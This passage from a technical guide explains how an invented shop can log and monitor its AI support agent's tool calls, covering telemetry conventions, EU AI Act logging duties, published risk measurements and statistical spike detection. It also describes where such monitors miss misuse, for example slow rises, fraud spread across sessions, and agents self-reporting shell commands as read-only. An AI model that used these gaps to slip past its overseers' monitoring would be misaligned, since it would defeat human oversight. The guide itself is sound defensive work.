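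| Field | Attribute | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Call identifier | gen_ai.tool.call.id | Recommended if available |
| Agent and version | gen_ai.agent.name and gen_ai.agent.version, on the agent's span | Required if available |
| User | None | – |
| Session | gen_ai.conversation.id, on the agent's span | Required if available |
| Tool | gen_ai.tool.name | Recommended |
| Tool version | None | – |
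| Risk tier | None | – |
| Arguments | gen_ai.tool.call.arguments | Off unless the deployer turns it on |
| Result | gen_ai.tool.call.result | Off unless the deployer turns it on |
| Error | error.type | Required if the call failed |
| Approval | None | – |
| Environment | None | – |

OpenTelemetry has general attributes for the user and the environment, which the shop could add. The shop has to invent its own attributes for the tier and the approval. Vendors already do this. Waxell's *MCP Span Attributes Reference*, for example, includes a company-specific attribute for calls that its product has blocked. But private attributes make two companies' records hard to compare, even if both use OpenTelemetry.

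The tool span's attributes don't include the session identifier. To count refunds per session, the shop has to either follow the link from each tool span to the agent's span or copy the identifier onto both spans, which OpenTelemetry permits. OpenTelemetry's *MCP* lists a similarly named attribute, mcp.session.id, but it identifies a session between an application and an MCP server. One such session could carry calls for many customers, so a shop that grouped its calls by this attribute might find 90 refunds in a single session.

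All the attributes in the table except error.type have the status "Development", which means they may still change, and they have changed often. Greptime (2026), a database company's account of the conventions, lists changes in every version from 1.37 to 1.41, including a renamed attribute for the model's provider. Programs that used version 1.36 or earlier are supposed to keep producing the old format until someone switches them, so two of a company's agents may follow different versions for months. According to OpenTelemetry's notice *Moved*, the project has since transferred the conventions to their own repository. TrueFoundry, which sells a gateway for AI models, describes the new version as unreleased and still changing. The shop should record which version of the conventions each agent uses, and translate the attributes into its own field names before it counts anything.

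Sampling is another risk, because many tracing systems save space by keeping only a fraction of spans. If the shop keeps one in ten, its 200 refunds appear on the chart as about 20. If an engineer later changes the setting to one in five, the same 200 appear as about 40. Under the conventions, programs should set the type of operation when a span begins, so the shop can set its sampler to keep every tool call and drop only other spans.

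### Recording faults that look like behaviour

Suppose the shop installs one package that records agents' tool calls and another that records MCP traffic. Its refund tool uses MCP, so both packages record every refund, and the chart shows 400 refunds when there were 200. According to the conventions, MCP instrumentation may trace the same calls as other instrumentation. Proxies add still more records. In the documentation of FastMCP, a framework for building MCP servers, one call through a proxy produces a span on the calling side, another at the proxy and more from the remote server. The shop can avoid counting a call more than once by counting only one kind of span or by counting distinct call identifiers. The second method fails for any tool whose records lack the identifier, which OpenTelemetry recommends but doesn't require.

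Retries are harder to count because only some of them are new calls by the agent. When the payment system doesn't respond in time, the network software may send the same request again. The gateway then records two requests, but the shop should count only one call because the agent made only one. If the model retries, it makes a new call with a new identifier. The shop should count that call too, because the customer may get her €42 twice.

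Renaming a tool can increase the number of high-risk calls more than any fraud. A catalogue can put unknown tools in the high tier as a precaution until someone reviews them. With that rule, if a supplier renames the order lookup, the shop's 5,100 daily lookups become high-risk at once, and the daily high-risk count under tiering by call rises from 220 to 5,320.

Renamed attributes are more dangerous because they usually make the count fall. One FastMCP update changed the format of its span names and renamed its session attribute. A chart that filters on the old names would drop to zero, and an alert set to trigger on a high count would never go off. After a similar change, Traceloop, which makes software for recording language-model calls, warned its users to update every query and alert that filters on the old names.

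Losing a log stream can also make the share of high-risk calls appear to rise. On an ordinary day, 220 of the shop's 20,000 calls are high-risk, or 1.1 per cent. If the stream that carries order and customer lookups fails, 9,100 low-risk calls disappear from the log and the high-risk share climbs to 2 per cent, though the agent's behaviour hasn't changed. When the stream recovers, it may deliver six hours of delayed records in a minute. These would appear as a spike on a chart based on arrival time, but would fill the gap on one based on the time of each call.

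The shop can catch most of these faults by comparing its log with another system's independent record. If the log has 400 refunds and the payment company's statement has 200, the error is in the recording, and it makes sense to rule this out before looking for a fraudster. If both have 400, the refunds are real. Internal tools have no outside statement, but the shop can number the calls within each session as the agent makes them. A missing number then points to a lost record, and a repeated number points to a duplicate. The shop can also schedule a harmless test call to each tool every few minutes, so that it quickly notices when records stop arriving.

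### What the arguments reveal

The arguments of the shop's calls contain email addresses, order numbers and searches. The notes that the agent adds to customers' files may contain anything a customer mentions, such as an illness that delayed a return. If an agent can use a shell, the arguments may include passwords. Results often reveal more than arguments, because a single lookup can return a customer's whole file. A full log is in effect a second copy of the customer database, and more people may have access to it than to the original.

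OpenTelemetry treats arguments and results as potentially sensitive and leaves them out by default. For the model's instructions and messages, it describes three options: record nothing, record the content in the span, or store the content elsewhere and put only a reference in the span. It recommends the third for production systems where volume or sensitive data is a concern, partly because the separate store can have its own access controls. The shop could handle arguments and results the same way.

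Another compromise is to store a hash, a short code computed from the text. The same text always produces the same code, so the shop can still find exact repeats. But a hash doesn't show whether a refund was for €42 or €4,200, and the shop can't apply new tiering rules to old hashes. If the shop hashes all the arguments together, the order number makes every code different, so fifty refunds of exactly €49.99, just under the approval limit, appear unrelated. Hashing each argument separately reveals the repetition but still hides the amount. Anyone with a list of customers' email addresses can also hash each address and look for matches. Including a secret key in the calculation prevents this as long as the key stays secret.

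Daily totals are the most private option. They would show that refunds had doubled, but the reviewer would have no sessions to open or amounts to compare, and so almost nothing to help tell fraud from a pallet of faulty kettles. Totals also can't show which sessions combined private data, outside text and a way to send information out.

This shop would do better to keep a few facts drawn from the arguments and results: the refund amount, the price of the order, whether an email went to the customer during the session, and how many customers' records a query returned. These are enough to apply the tiering-by-call rules and to notice the €4,200 refund. The shop can then keep the full content for perhaps 30 days, in storage that only investigators can open. Storage costs are no reason to keep less, since six months of calls come to about 3.7 million records, which at one kilobyte each would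 fit on a cheap memory stick.

### What the EU AI Act requires

EU law sets a minimum period for keeping logs from AI systems that the AI Act classes as "high-risk". The Act classifies whole systems by their purpose, regardless of their tools' risk tiers. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) summarises the two groups of high-risk systems. Annex III covers uses such as recruitment, credit checks, life and health insurance pricing, education and law enforcement. Annex I covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices, toys and lifts. A recruitment agent that ranks job applicants would normally be high-risk under the Act, even if all its tools are read-only. A support agent that answers shoppers and pays refunds is in neither group, however many of its tools are in the high tier.

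Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically over their lifetime. This duty falls on the provider, the company that develops the system or has it developed and sells it under its own name. The recorded events must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. The article doesn't mention tool calls, so a log could meet the requirement and still lack several of the fields in the shop's record.

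The European Commission's *Article 26* lists deployers' own duties, which are to monitor the system's operation, keep its logs for at least six months, and inform providers and authorities of risks or incidents. The retention duty covers only automatically generated logs under the deployer's control, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Deployers must keep these logs longer if the system's purpose requires it, though other EU or national law, particularly data-protection law, can provide otherwise. Financial institutions meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules in financial services law. If a supplier hosts the agent and keeps the logs, the deployer may have very little to retain, so its contract should guarantee access to the tool-call records. Risk tiers, baselines and counts are one way to do the monitoring, but Article 26 doesn't require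 them.

These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the systems in Annex III, sixteen months later than planned, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the products that Annex I covers. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) confirms that the new dates apply to both providers and deployers. The dates are fixed, and Legal 500 advises companies not to count on a further delay if technical standards are late. Systems already on the market before the relevant date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, with a separate rule for systems meant for public authorities. It isn't obvious whether giving an existing agent a new tool would count as such a change.

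Some of the Act's other duties already apply to the invented shop, though none concerns logs. Providers and deployers have had an AI literacy duty since 2 February 2025, and it now requires them to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy. Since 2 August 2026, companies that offer a chatbot under their own brand have had to make clear to customers that they are dealing with an AI system.

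## What published measurements show

On an ordinary day, 1.1 per cent of the invented shop's tool calls are high-risk under tiering by call. The shop cannot use either of two large studies from early 2026 to judge whether that rate is normal. In one, 0.8 per cent of agents' actions appear to be irreversible, while in the other, tools that act on the world make up 65 per cent of use. The figures differ by a factor of about 80 because the studies counted different things.

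### A sample of 998,481 calls

The 0.8 per cent comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Anthropic develops the Claude models, which thousands of businesses use to run their own agents through its public API. In late 2025 and early 2026, Anthropic drew a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from this traffic. It sampled individual calls because it couldn't link them into sessions.

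Claude then read each call in context, including the developer's instructions and the conversation up to that point, and scored it from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. A risk score of 1 means a mistake would have no consequences, and 10 means the action could cause substantial harm. Low autonomy means the agent seems to be following explicit instructions, and high autonomy means it is working independently. Anthropic set no rigid criteria for each level, so that Claude could consider factors the researchers hadn't foreseen. As a result, the scores are better for comparing actions than for judging a single one. Anthropic then grouped similar actions into clusters and averaged the scores in each.

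About 8,000 calls in the sample, or 0.8 per cent, appeared to be irreversible actions, such as emailing a customer. About 80 per cent of calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73 per cent of calls. That share was 87 per cent for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67 per cent for highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler.

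The first five clusters in this table are Anthropic's examples of high average risk. The last two come from its examples of high autonomy.

| Cluster | Average risk | Average autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Building disguised backdoors that steal API keys | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Moving containers of sodium and other reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
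| Responding to fires and giving fire-safety information | 3.6 | 5.2 |
| Deploying bug fixes to live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 1.7 | 7.6 |

The scores don't match a ranking of tools by whether they write data or whether their effects can be undone. Retrieving a medical record changes nothing, yet it scores twice as high as trading cryptocurrency. Sending a meeting reminder is irreversible, but it scores 1.7, which seems right. Each cluster's score is an average, so one at 3.6 could contain a few calls that deserve a 9.

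### What the sample leaves out

Anthropic looked at each tool call separately, so it couldn't see dangerous combinations, such as reading a customer's file and then emailing a stranger.

Many of the riskiest calls may not have been real. Anthropic believes that a lot of the apparent data theft came from evaluations, in which researchers or security teams stage an attack, and it could not tell whether the cryptocurrency trades went through. The sample also covers only one company's models, and Anthropic would not see a safeguard outside the model's context, such as a payment company's own refund limit.

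To protect privacy, Anthropic drops any cluster with too few distinct calls or customers, so the clusters leave out rare behaviour. A single customer running a large fraud through an agent might never appear among them, however many calls the fraud took. This gap may grow, because Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially in future studies, according to its *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), which accompanies a later project.

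Long sessions also count for more than short ones, because they contain more calls. If a coding agent makes 200 calls in one session and a support agent makes ten in another, and each makes one irreversible call, then both sessions contain an irreversible action but just under 1 per cent of the calls are irreversible. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of Anthropic's sample, and no other field for more than a few per cent. Developers can usually reverse an edit to a file, so the large amount of coding in the sample probably lowers the irreversible share.

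### Counting tools by download

Outsiders can't see Anthropic's traffic, so *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) examines tools that developers publish. Stein works at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, and at the University of Oxford. Stein found 73,338 possible MCP servers on GitHub, a code-hosting site, and Smithery, a registry of MCP servers. After removing duplicates, documentation and unrelated code, among other things, Stein had 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools.

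Claude Sonnet 4.5 sorted the tools into perception, reasoning and action, following NIST's taxonomy. About 36 per cent were action tools. It also labelled each server as narrow-purpose, such as one that only sends cryptocurrency, or general-purpose, such as one that controls a web browser.

Stein estimated use from monthly download counts in two public registries of software packages, which covered 3,854 of the servers and 42,498 of the tools. By this measure, action tools rose from 27 per cent of use in November 2024 to 65 per cent in February 2026. Among servers published by registered companies, they rose from 21 to 71 per cent. Much of the growth came from browser and computer-control tools, and general-purpose tools as a whole rose from 41 to 50 per cent of downloads.

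Downloads, however, count how often a server is installed rather than how often agents call it. A developer who tries a server once adds as much to the total as a company whose agent calls it 10,000 times a day. A coding agent that reinstalls the same server on every new virtual machine may add a download each time, while servers that run remotely may need no download. Stein cautions that the figures may mostly indicate which tools developers are trying out.

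The study also treats each download as one use of every tool on the server. Suppose the invented shop published its ten tools as one server. Four of them change something: the customer note, the return label, the email and the refund. Actions would make up 40 per cent of the tool use counted for each download, whether the agent issued 200 refunds that day or 20,000.

The rise from 27 to 65 per cent reflects changes in which servers people downloaded but does not reflect changes in the servers themselves, because Stein collected each server's list of tools only once, on 1 October 2025 for older servers and 1 February 2026 for newer ones. If a read-only server gained a tool for deleting files in the summer of 2025, for example, its downloads from before that change also count as partly action.

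The study is still useful as an early indicator of what agents are becoming able to do, which a regulator may want to know before anyone reports harm. Stein found 47 public servers that could execute payments in January 2025 and 1,578 in February 2026. The Bank of England has worked with the institute on this kind of monitoring. But the method can't detect a spike in calls, because it doesn't measure them.

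### How the definition sets the rate

| | Anthropic | Stein |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as one unit | One tool call | One tool on a server that somebody downloaded |
| Period | Late 2025 to early 2026 | November 2024 to February 2026 |
| What counts as risky here | The action appears irreversible | The tool can change something outside the model |
| Who applied the label | Claude, for each call in context | Claude Sonnet 4.5, once for each tool |
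| Share | 0.8 per cent | 65 per cent (latest month) |

An agent that corrects a typo in a file has taken an action that it can reverse with another edit. Stein's category includes this call, but Anthropic's does not. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) makes this distinction by labelling a tool "write" if someone can correct its effects later and "destructive" if nobody can undo them. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) rates the severity of 24 office tools, of which ten take consequential actions and six of those ten do so irreversibly. The "irreversible" label is debatable, though, because the six include adding text to a file, which many people would consider easy to undo.

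The share of action tools also depends on whether tools are weighted by downloads. Under the same definition, action tools make up 36 per cent of all the tools Stein found but nearly 65 per cent of downloads over the whole period.

For coding agents, the results depend heavily on how researchers classify shell commands. In the experiments in *EPISTEME* (2026), agents had to declare the purpose of their shell commands. Two models made 6,998 calls over 400 completed runs, and 30 per cent of the calls changed something, mostly by editing files. The agents declared 96.3 per cent of their 3,714 shell commands to be read-only. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) instead places every shell command in an "execute/write" group. Under that rule, at least 81 per cent of the same 6,998 calls would count as execute or write. That rule is too broad for measuring risk, but the 30 per cent figure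 relies on the agents' own declarations, which are weak evidence if the purpose is to catch an agent misbehaving.

The shell's risk tier also affects results outside pure software work. *Agents for Everyone* (2026) counted 5,816 tool calls at a workshop for people who maintain scientific databases. Of these, 14 per cent wrote or edited files and 47 per cent used the shell. The share of calls that could change something was therefore 61 per cent if shell calls are included and 14 per cent if they are not.

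The share of calls that write or edit depends on the kind of work, even when the definition stays roughly the same. Agents that develop research ideas spend most of their time reading, and *IdeaTrail* (2026) found that only 9.5 per cent of about 122,000 calls wrote or edited anything. A company that used this figure as the expected rate for its coding agent would mistake normal editing for a serious problem.

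Studies can also measure risk by whole conversation. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports early results from a Stanford laboratory's study of roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. In over half of them, people delegated consequential tasks to Claude, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. Legal and financial questions were prominent, and Claude may answer these with advice alone, without calling a tool. Shares of under 1 per cent and over 50 per cent can therefore both be correct for one company's products, because they count different units.

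The invented shop's own log can produce much the same spread. The table shows four definitions applied to an ordinary day and to the Thursday when only refunds double. It doesn't account for the few database queries that change data.

| What counts as risky | Calls on an ordinary day | Share of 20,000 calls | Share on Thursday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes anything | 2,900 | 14.5% | 15.3% |
| High tier, by tool | 1,900 | 9.5% | 10.4% |
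| Nobody can undo it (emails and refunds) | 1,100 | 5.5% | 6.4% |
| High tier, by call | 220 | 1.1% | 2.1% |

On an ordinary day, the shop's irreversible share is about seven times Anthropic's 0.8 per cent. This is not alarming, because support agents send emails, while coding agents mostly read and edit files. The shop's high-tier share of 1.1 per cent is close to Anthropic's figure only by coincidence, because that tier leaves out almost all emails. A high-risk rate can't be interpreted without its definition, and anyone who publishes one should also state the unit and the kind of work.

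### How reliable a model's risk labels are

Language models assigned the labels in both large studies, so the results contain the models' errors. Stein tested the labels by asking 14 people with a master's degree or doctorate in machine learning to label a hundred items each without seeing the model's answers. They agreed with the model 81 per cent of the time on whether a tool was for perception, reasoning or action. Six of them agreed with the model 72 per cent of the time on whether a server was narrow-purpose or general-purpose.

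Such percentages sound better than they are when one answer is much more common than the other. About a fifth of the servers are general-purpose, so two people who labelled servers at random in that proportion would still agree on about two thirds of them. Fleiss' kappa, a standard measure of agreement between several people, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

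A kappa of 0 means people agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means they always agree. Stein reports 0.7 (good) for perception, reasoning and action, but only 0.3 (fair) for the purpose of the server. Stein defines these values as agreement across the human validators. If so, the validators had rather different ideas of what "general-purpose" means, and no model could have matched them all. A clearer definition would probably help more than a better model.

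The check also provides little evidence about the tools that most affect the result. Servers from registered companies hold under 5 per cent of the tools but received 45 million of the 78 million downloads. A random sample of 100 tools would include about five of theirs. If the model mislabelled the tools on one very popular browser server, the 65 per cent figure could change more than if it mislabelled thousands of rarely downloaded tools.

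Anthropic also checked some of its labels by hand. Claude was nearly always right when it labelled a call as having no person involved, but it sometimes labelled a person as involved when none was, for example when the text included a user's message only because the agent was moderating it. The 73 per cent is therefore an upper bound, and Anthropic expects the 80 per cent to be an upper bound on direct human oversight.

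The post gives no error rate for the 0.8 per cent figure. With nearly a million calls, sampling error is only about 0.02 percentage points either way, so almost all the uncertainty comes from possible labelling errors. If Claude had wrongly marked one in 250 reversible calls as irreversible, about half of the 0.8 per cent would be mistakes. Irreversible calls that Claude missed would make the figure too low, and it is impossible to tell from the total which error is larger.

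Cluster names need even more caution. In its guidance for outside researchers, Anthropic warns that the descriptions Claude writes sometimes "assume the worst". The instructions for naming clusters slightly favour names that clearly describe harm, and Claude tends to find a problem when asked for one. Correct answers given without hedging may be labelled "overconfidence". Two runs on the same data also produce different clusters. Anthropic therefore advises against using clusters to measure how common a harm is. It recommends fixed categories instead, with a "nothing notable" option where a question asks about problems. The guidance concerns conversations, but the February study also used Anthropic's privacy-preserving analysis tool, so the warning very likely applies to its clusters. The study's cluster about disguised backdoors shows that Claude described some tool calls that way, but it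 is poor evidence of how many people were stealing keys.

A model may not even give the same answer each time it is given the same case. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, uses a model to decide whether certain agent actions may run. It tests the model by repeating the same case, and treats a split such as six approvals and four refusals as a sign that the written policy is too vague. The invented shop could run the same test before relying on a model to assign its tiers. It could also have a person label some calls without seeing the model's answers, including extra calls from the high tier and the most-used tools, where errors would distort the count most.

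### Measurements over time

A series of rates measured over time is more useful for monitoring than a single rate. No published series of tool calls by risk tier has turned up so far from any provider, platform or regulator. One may exist, since companies such as OpenAI and Microsoft publish a great deal about their agents. Anthropic plans to extend its analysis over time and says its method could track whether use is moving towards riskier and more autonomous tasks.

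Several newer datasets come close to measuring tool use by risk level. *SWE-chat* (2026) breaks down 1,996,558 tool calls from real users of coding agents, about twice as many as in Anthropic's sample, but by type of tool. Anyone with the underlying records could sort the calls into risk tiers, although shell commands would again be hard to classify. A later Anthropic study covers about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, between October 2025 and April 2026. The estimated value of a typical task rose by about 25 per cent over those seven months, so the work agents do may be changing even when the number of tool calls stays the same.

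Another series from Claude Code shows how hard such changes are to interpret. Anthropic measured how long the agent worked before stopping. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The growth was smooth across model releases, which suggests that better models were not the only cause. Users may also have come to trust the agent with more ambitious work. After mid-January the figure fell somewhat. Anthropic's best guess is that the number of users had doubled, bringing in different people, and that others had returned from holiday projects to narrower tasks at work. Anthropic could not separate these effects, even with complete sessions from its own product.

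## Setting a baseline and detecting a spike

The invented shop can't learn what is normal from published rates, so it has to use its own records. Its baseline is the pattern of calls the shop expects when the agent works as intended, including how much that pattern varies from day to day. A spike is a rise that this variation doesn't explain.

The shop has since revised one tiering rule. Refunds under €10, about 60 a day, now count as medium-risk because a bad one costs little. That leaves 160 high-risk calls on an average day: 140 refunds, 15 emails to someone other than the customer, and 5 database queries. The shop recounted past weeks under the new rule so that its charts don't show a false drop from 220 to 160.

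### Count, rate and share

Let H be the number of high-risk calls in a day, S the number of sessions and N the number of all tool calls.

| Measure | Formula | Ordinary day |
|---|---|---|
| Count | H | 160 |
| Rate per session | H ÷ S | 160 ÷ 2,000 = 0.08 |
| Share of all calls | H ÷ N | 160 ÷ 20,000 = 0.8% |

The share of calls that are high-risk is the easiest of these measures to misread, because it also depends on the number of other calls. Suppose an engineer adds a cache so that the agent no longer looks up the same order or policy twice, and other calls fall by half, from 19,840 to 9,920. The share then rises from 0.8 to 1.6 per cent, even though the agent still makes 160 high-risk calls. The opposite error, missing a real increase, is more dangerous. If a fault makes the agent repeat every lookup and other calls double to 39,680, high-risk calls could double to 320 while the share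 stayed at 0.8 per cent.

The rate per session works better on busy days. During a sale with 3,000 sessions, the shop should expect 240 high-risk calls, and the rate stays at 0.08. But a rush of harmless sessions can hide a real rise in high-risk calls. If 500 extra customers ask about late parcels on the day that fraudsters obtain 40 extra refunds, the rate is still 200 ÷ 2,500 = 0.08.

The shop should set alerts on both the count and the rate, and use the share mainly to help explain an alert.

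### Control limits

About half of all days are above average, so the shop needs a rule for how far above average counts as a spike. Factory quality control commonly uses a control limit, usually the average plus three standard deviations. The standard deviation, written σ (sigma), measures how far a typical day is from the average, and its square is the variance.

If high-risk calls arrive independently of one another and at a steady average rate, the daily counts follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean:

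upper limit = 160 + 3 × √160 = 160 + 37.9 ≈ 198

Chance alone would push the count to this limit on about one day in 500.

Real counts usually vary more than this. Weekends are quieter, a sale brings a wave of returns, and a customer who needs one refund often needs several. Suppose the shop checks its last four weeks and finds that the variance is four times the mean:

upper limit = 160 + 3 × √(4 × 160) = 160 + 75.9 ≈ 236

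A day with 230 high-risk calls is therefore an alarm if the counts are Poisson, because it is 5.5 standard deviations above the average. It is not an alarm if the variance is four times the mean, because it is then only 2.8 standard deviations above. If the shop used the Poisson limit of 198 when the true variance was four times the mean, it would get a false alarm on about one day in fourteen.

Four weeks of data are also too little to set the limit precisely. With 28 daily counts, a measured ratio of 4 is compatible with a true ratio between about 2.5 and 7.4 (a 95 per cent interval, assuming roughly bell-shaped counts), so the limit could be anywhere from 220 to 263. Comparing Mondays with Mondays removes some variation but leaves fewer days to compare. For this shop, 230 calls would justify a quick look at the log but nothing more drastic.

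### Counting by session

Some misuse barely changes the daily total. For example, if fraudsters run five sessions in one day and get the agent to make four high-risk calls in each, the total rises from 160 to 180, which is well below both limits.

The same five sessions look extraordinary one at a time. At a mean of 0.08 high-risk calls per session, and if calls are independent, the chance of four or more in one session is

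1 − e^(−0.08) × (1 + 0.08 + 0.08²/2 + 0.08³/6) ≈ 0.0000016

or about 1.6 in a million. With 2,000 sessions a day, the shop would see one such session about every ten months, so five in a day would seem to prove that something was wrong.

That conclusion depends on the calls being independent, and they aren't. A customer who sends back four items may need four refunds, all of them correct. Here is what the invented shop's log might show over 30 days, next to what independence would predict:

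| High-risk calls in the session | Sessions expected if calls were independent | Sessions in the log |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55,387 | 56,380 |
| 1 | 4,431 | 2,800 |
| 2 | 177 | 600 |
| 3 | 5 | 140 |
| 4 or more | 0.1 | 80 |

Both columns have nearly the same average, but the log contains 800 times as many sessions with four or more high-risk calls, or 2.7 on an ordinary day. The shop should therefore base its limit on the sessions it has observed. An alarm set at eight such sessions in a day would go off by chance about once in 160 days, assuming that sessions, unlike calls, are independent of one another. If the five fraudulent sessions were added to an ordinary day, it would go off about half the time. This is much weaker detection than one would expect from the figure of 1.6 in a million, but still far better than using the daily total, which would have to rise by 38 or 76 calls.

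### Slow rises

A daily limit also misses a small rise that lasts. If fraudsters add 20 high-risk calls every day, the average becomes 180, and the count reaches 236 only about once in ten weeks. A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up the small excesses instead. Each day the shop computes

C(today) = max(0, C(yesterday) + count − 160 − k)

and raises an alarm when C reaches a threshold h. The slack k stops ordinary variation from accumulating, and the "max" stops a run of quiet days from building up credit that would hide a later rise. Half the rise that the shop wants to detect is a reasonable value for k, here 10, and five standard deviations is a reasonable h, here 126.

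| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk calls | 176 | 191 | 164 | 187 | 203 | 158 | 182 | 195 | 169 | 186 | 172 | 184 |
| C | 6 | 27 | 21 | 38 | 71 | 59 | 71 | 96 | 95 | 111 | 113 | 127 |

The chart raises an alarm on day 12, although no single day came near 236 calls. By a standard approximation, the chart with these settings takes an average of 12 days to detect a rise of 20 calls a day and gives a false alarm about once every 13 months. A lower threshold would detect the rise sooner but give more false alarms.

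The choice of k follows from the general form of CUSUM, which adds the logarithm of the ratio of each observation's likelihood after the change to its likelihood before. For Poisson counts with a mean of 160 before the change and 180 after, this logarithm changes sign at 169.8 calls, very close to the midpoint of 170. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses the general form to find the step at which a language model's reasoning moves from uncertainty to confidence.

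For a given rate of false alarms, there is a minimum average delay in detecting a change. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) explains that CUSUM approaches this minimum when false alarms are rare, and cites a recent call to make such alarms standard for monitoring deployed language models. But the result assumes that the distributions before and after the change are known, and a shop seldom knows in advance what fraud will look like.

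Investigators can also use CUSUM to estimate when a change began. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026), which uses the method to find attack text inside prompts, describes the usual rule that the change probably began when the sum was last at zero. In the table, that is just before day 1.

A growing business would trigger the alarm too. The shop can avoid this by replacing the fixed 160 with 0.08 times the number of sessions that day.

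### Changes in the mix of tools

Counting high-risk calls misses harm done through calls in the lower tiers, such as copying customer records with 400 extra database queries that each read one record. A distance between distributions can reveal this, because it compares how calls divide among all ten tools. The population stability index (PSI), which banks use to check whether loan applicants have changed, is one such distance:

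PSI = Σ (p − q) × ln(p ÷ q)

Here p is a tool's share of calls in the baseline, q is its share on the day in question, and the sum runs over all tools. The other nine tools shrink in proportion, so the calculation can treat them as one:

| Tool | Baseline share | Share on the day | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database query | 800 ÷ 20,000 = 4.00% | 1,200 ÷ 20,400 = 5.88% | 0.00726 |
| All others | 96.00% | 94.12% | 0.00037 |
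| **PSI** | | | **0.00763** |

By the usual rule of thumb, a PSI under 0.10 means little change, and a PSI of 0.25 or more means the change is large enough to act on. The shop would therefore ignore a PSI of 0.00763. The PSI would reach 0.10 only with about 1,900 extra queries in a day.

Ba (2026), in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems*, explains why fixed thresholds work badly. The PSI that can arise by chance depends on the number of categories and the sample sizes. With n calls in the baseline and m on the day, the quantity to check is PSI × nm ÷ (n + m), which follows a chi-squared distribution if nothing has changed. For a baseline of 28 days, or 560,000 calls, the multiplier is 19,683 and the result is 150. With ten tools, the result would exceed 16.9 by chance only 5 per cent of the time, so the extra queries stand out. Nearly all of the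 PSI comes from the database tool, so the shop knows where to look.

A simpler formula, PSI × m, is correct only if the baseline is so large that its sampling error doesn't matter. When Ba simulated comparisons between two samples of 1,000 with no real change, the simpler formula gave false alarms in 31.6 per cent of them instead of 5 per cent.

The chi-squared limit shares the Poisson limit's weakness of assuming that calls are independent. If clustering makes the counts vary four times as much as independent calls would, a rough correction is to divide 150 by four. The result, 38, is still well above the limit of 16.9, but a smaller change might fall below it after the correction. A permutation test is safer. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) describes the procedure, in which the analyst pools the two samples, repeatedly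 splits the pool at random, and checks how often a random split gives a distance as large as the real one. The shop should shuffle whole sessions or, better, whole days, since shuffling single calls would break up the clusters.

PSI is also undefined when a tool has no calls in one of the periods, because the formula then divides by zero or takes the logarithm of zero. For such cases, Ba recommends the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two and so stays defined. According to *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025), this divergence can't exceed ln 2, or about 0.69, whereas PSI has no upper bound. The shop's 400 extra queries give a divergence of only 0.00095, so this measure also needs a limit based on the shop's own data.

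Neither distance accounts for risk. If refunds double from 200 to 400, the PSI is 0.0068, less than for the extra queries. A harmless shift from order lookups to policy searches could produce a larger value than either. *MCPShield* (2026), a security layer for agents that use MCP tools, has a language model compare a baseline window with a recent one and score the change from 1 to 5. It instructs the model not to treat change alone as malicious, and to give high scores only to behaviour that conflicts with a tool's description or has risky side effects. The shop's staff could use the same rule.

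A distance between observed and expected behaviour can still give earlier warning than a count of prohibited actions. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (2026) reports a simulation with eight kinds of action, one of them prohibited. At a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent or less, the distance gave a median warning of 65 steps before the violation, while the count gave 12. The simulation favours the distance because it was built so that the harmless actions changed first, and an attacker who goes straight for the refund tool would not give this early warning.

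### What to profile, and in which groups

In *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"), a survey of attacks on AI agents, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) advise deployers to profile the mix of tools, call rates, arguments, retrieval risk and cost, and to learn a separate baseline for each deployment. Retrieval risk is a score for the documents the agent reads, based on signs such as an unknown source or text phrased as instructions. They also suggest tracking the share of actions outside the agent's permitted role, and watching for loops and activity at odd hours. They base this advice on a literature review and did not test it experimentally.

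Arguments and cost belong on the list because they show changes that counts alone miss. If the invented shop's average refund is €42, it pays out €8,400 on a normal day. A single refund of €4,200 would increase that by half.

Grouping the calls can matter as much as choosing the measure. The table shows three days at the shop, two of them with 232 high-risk calls:

| | Returns sessions | High-risk calls per returns session | Other sessions | High-risk calls per other session | Total high-risk calls |
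|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 400 | 0.36 | 1,600 | 0.01 | 160 |
| Faulty kettles | 600 | 0.36 | 1,600 | 0.01 | 232 |
| Agent repeats refunds | 400 | 0.54 | 1,600 | 0.01 | 232 |

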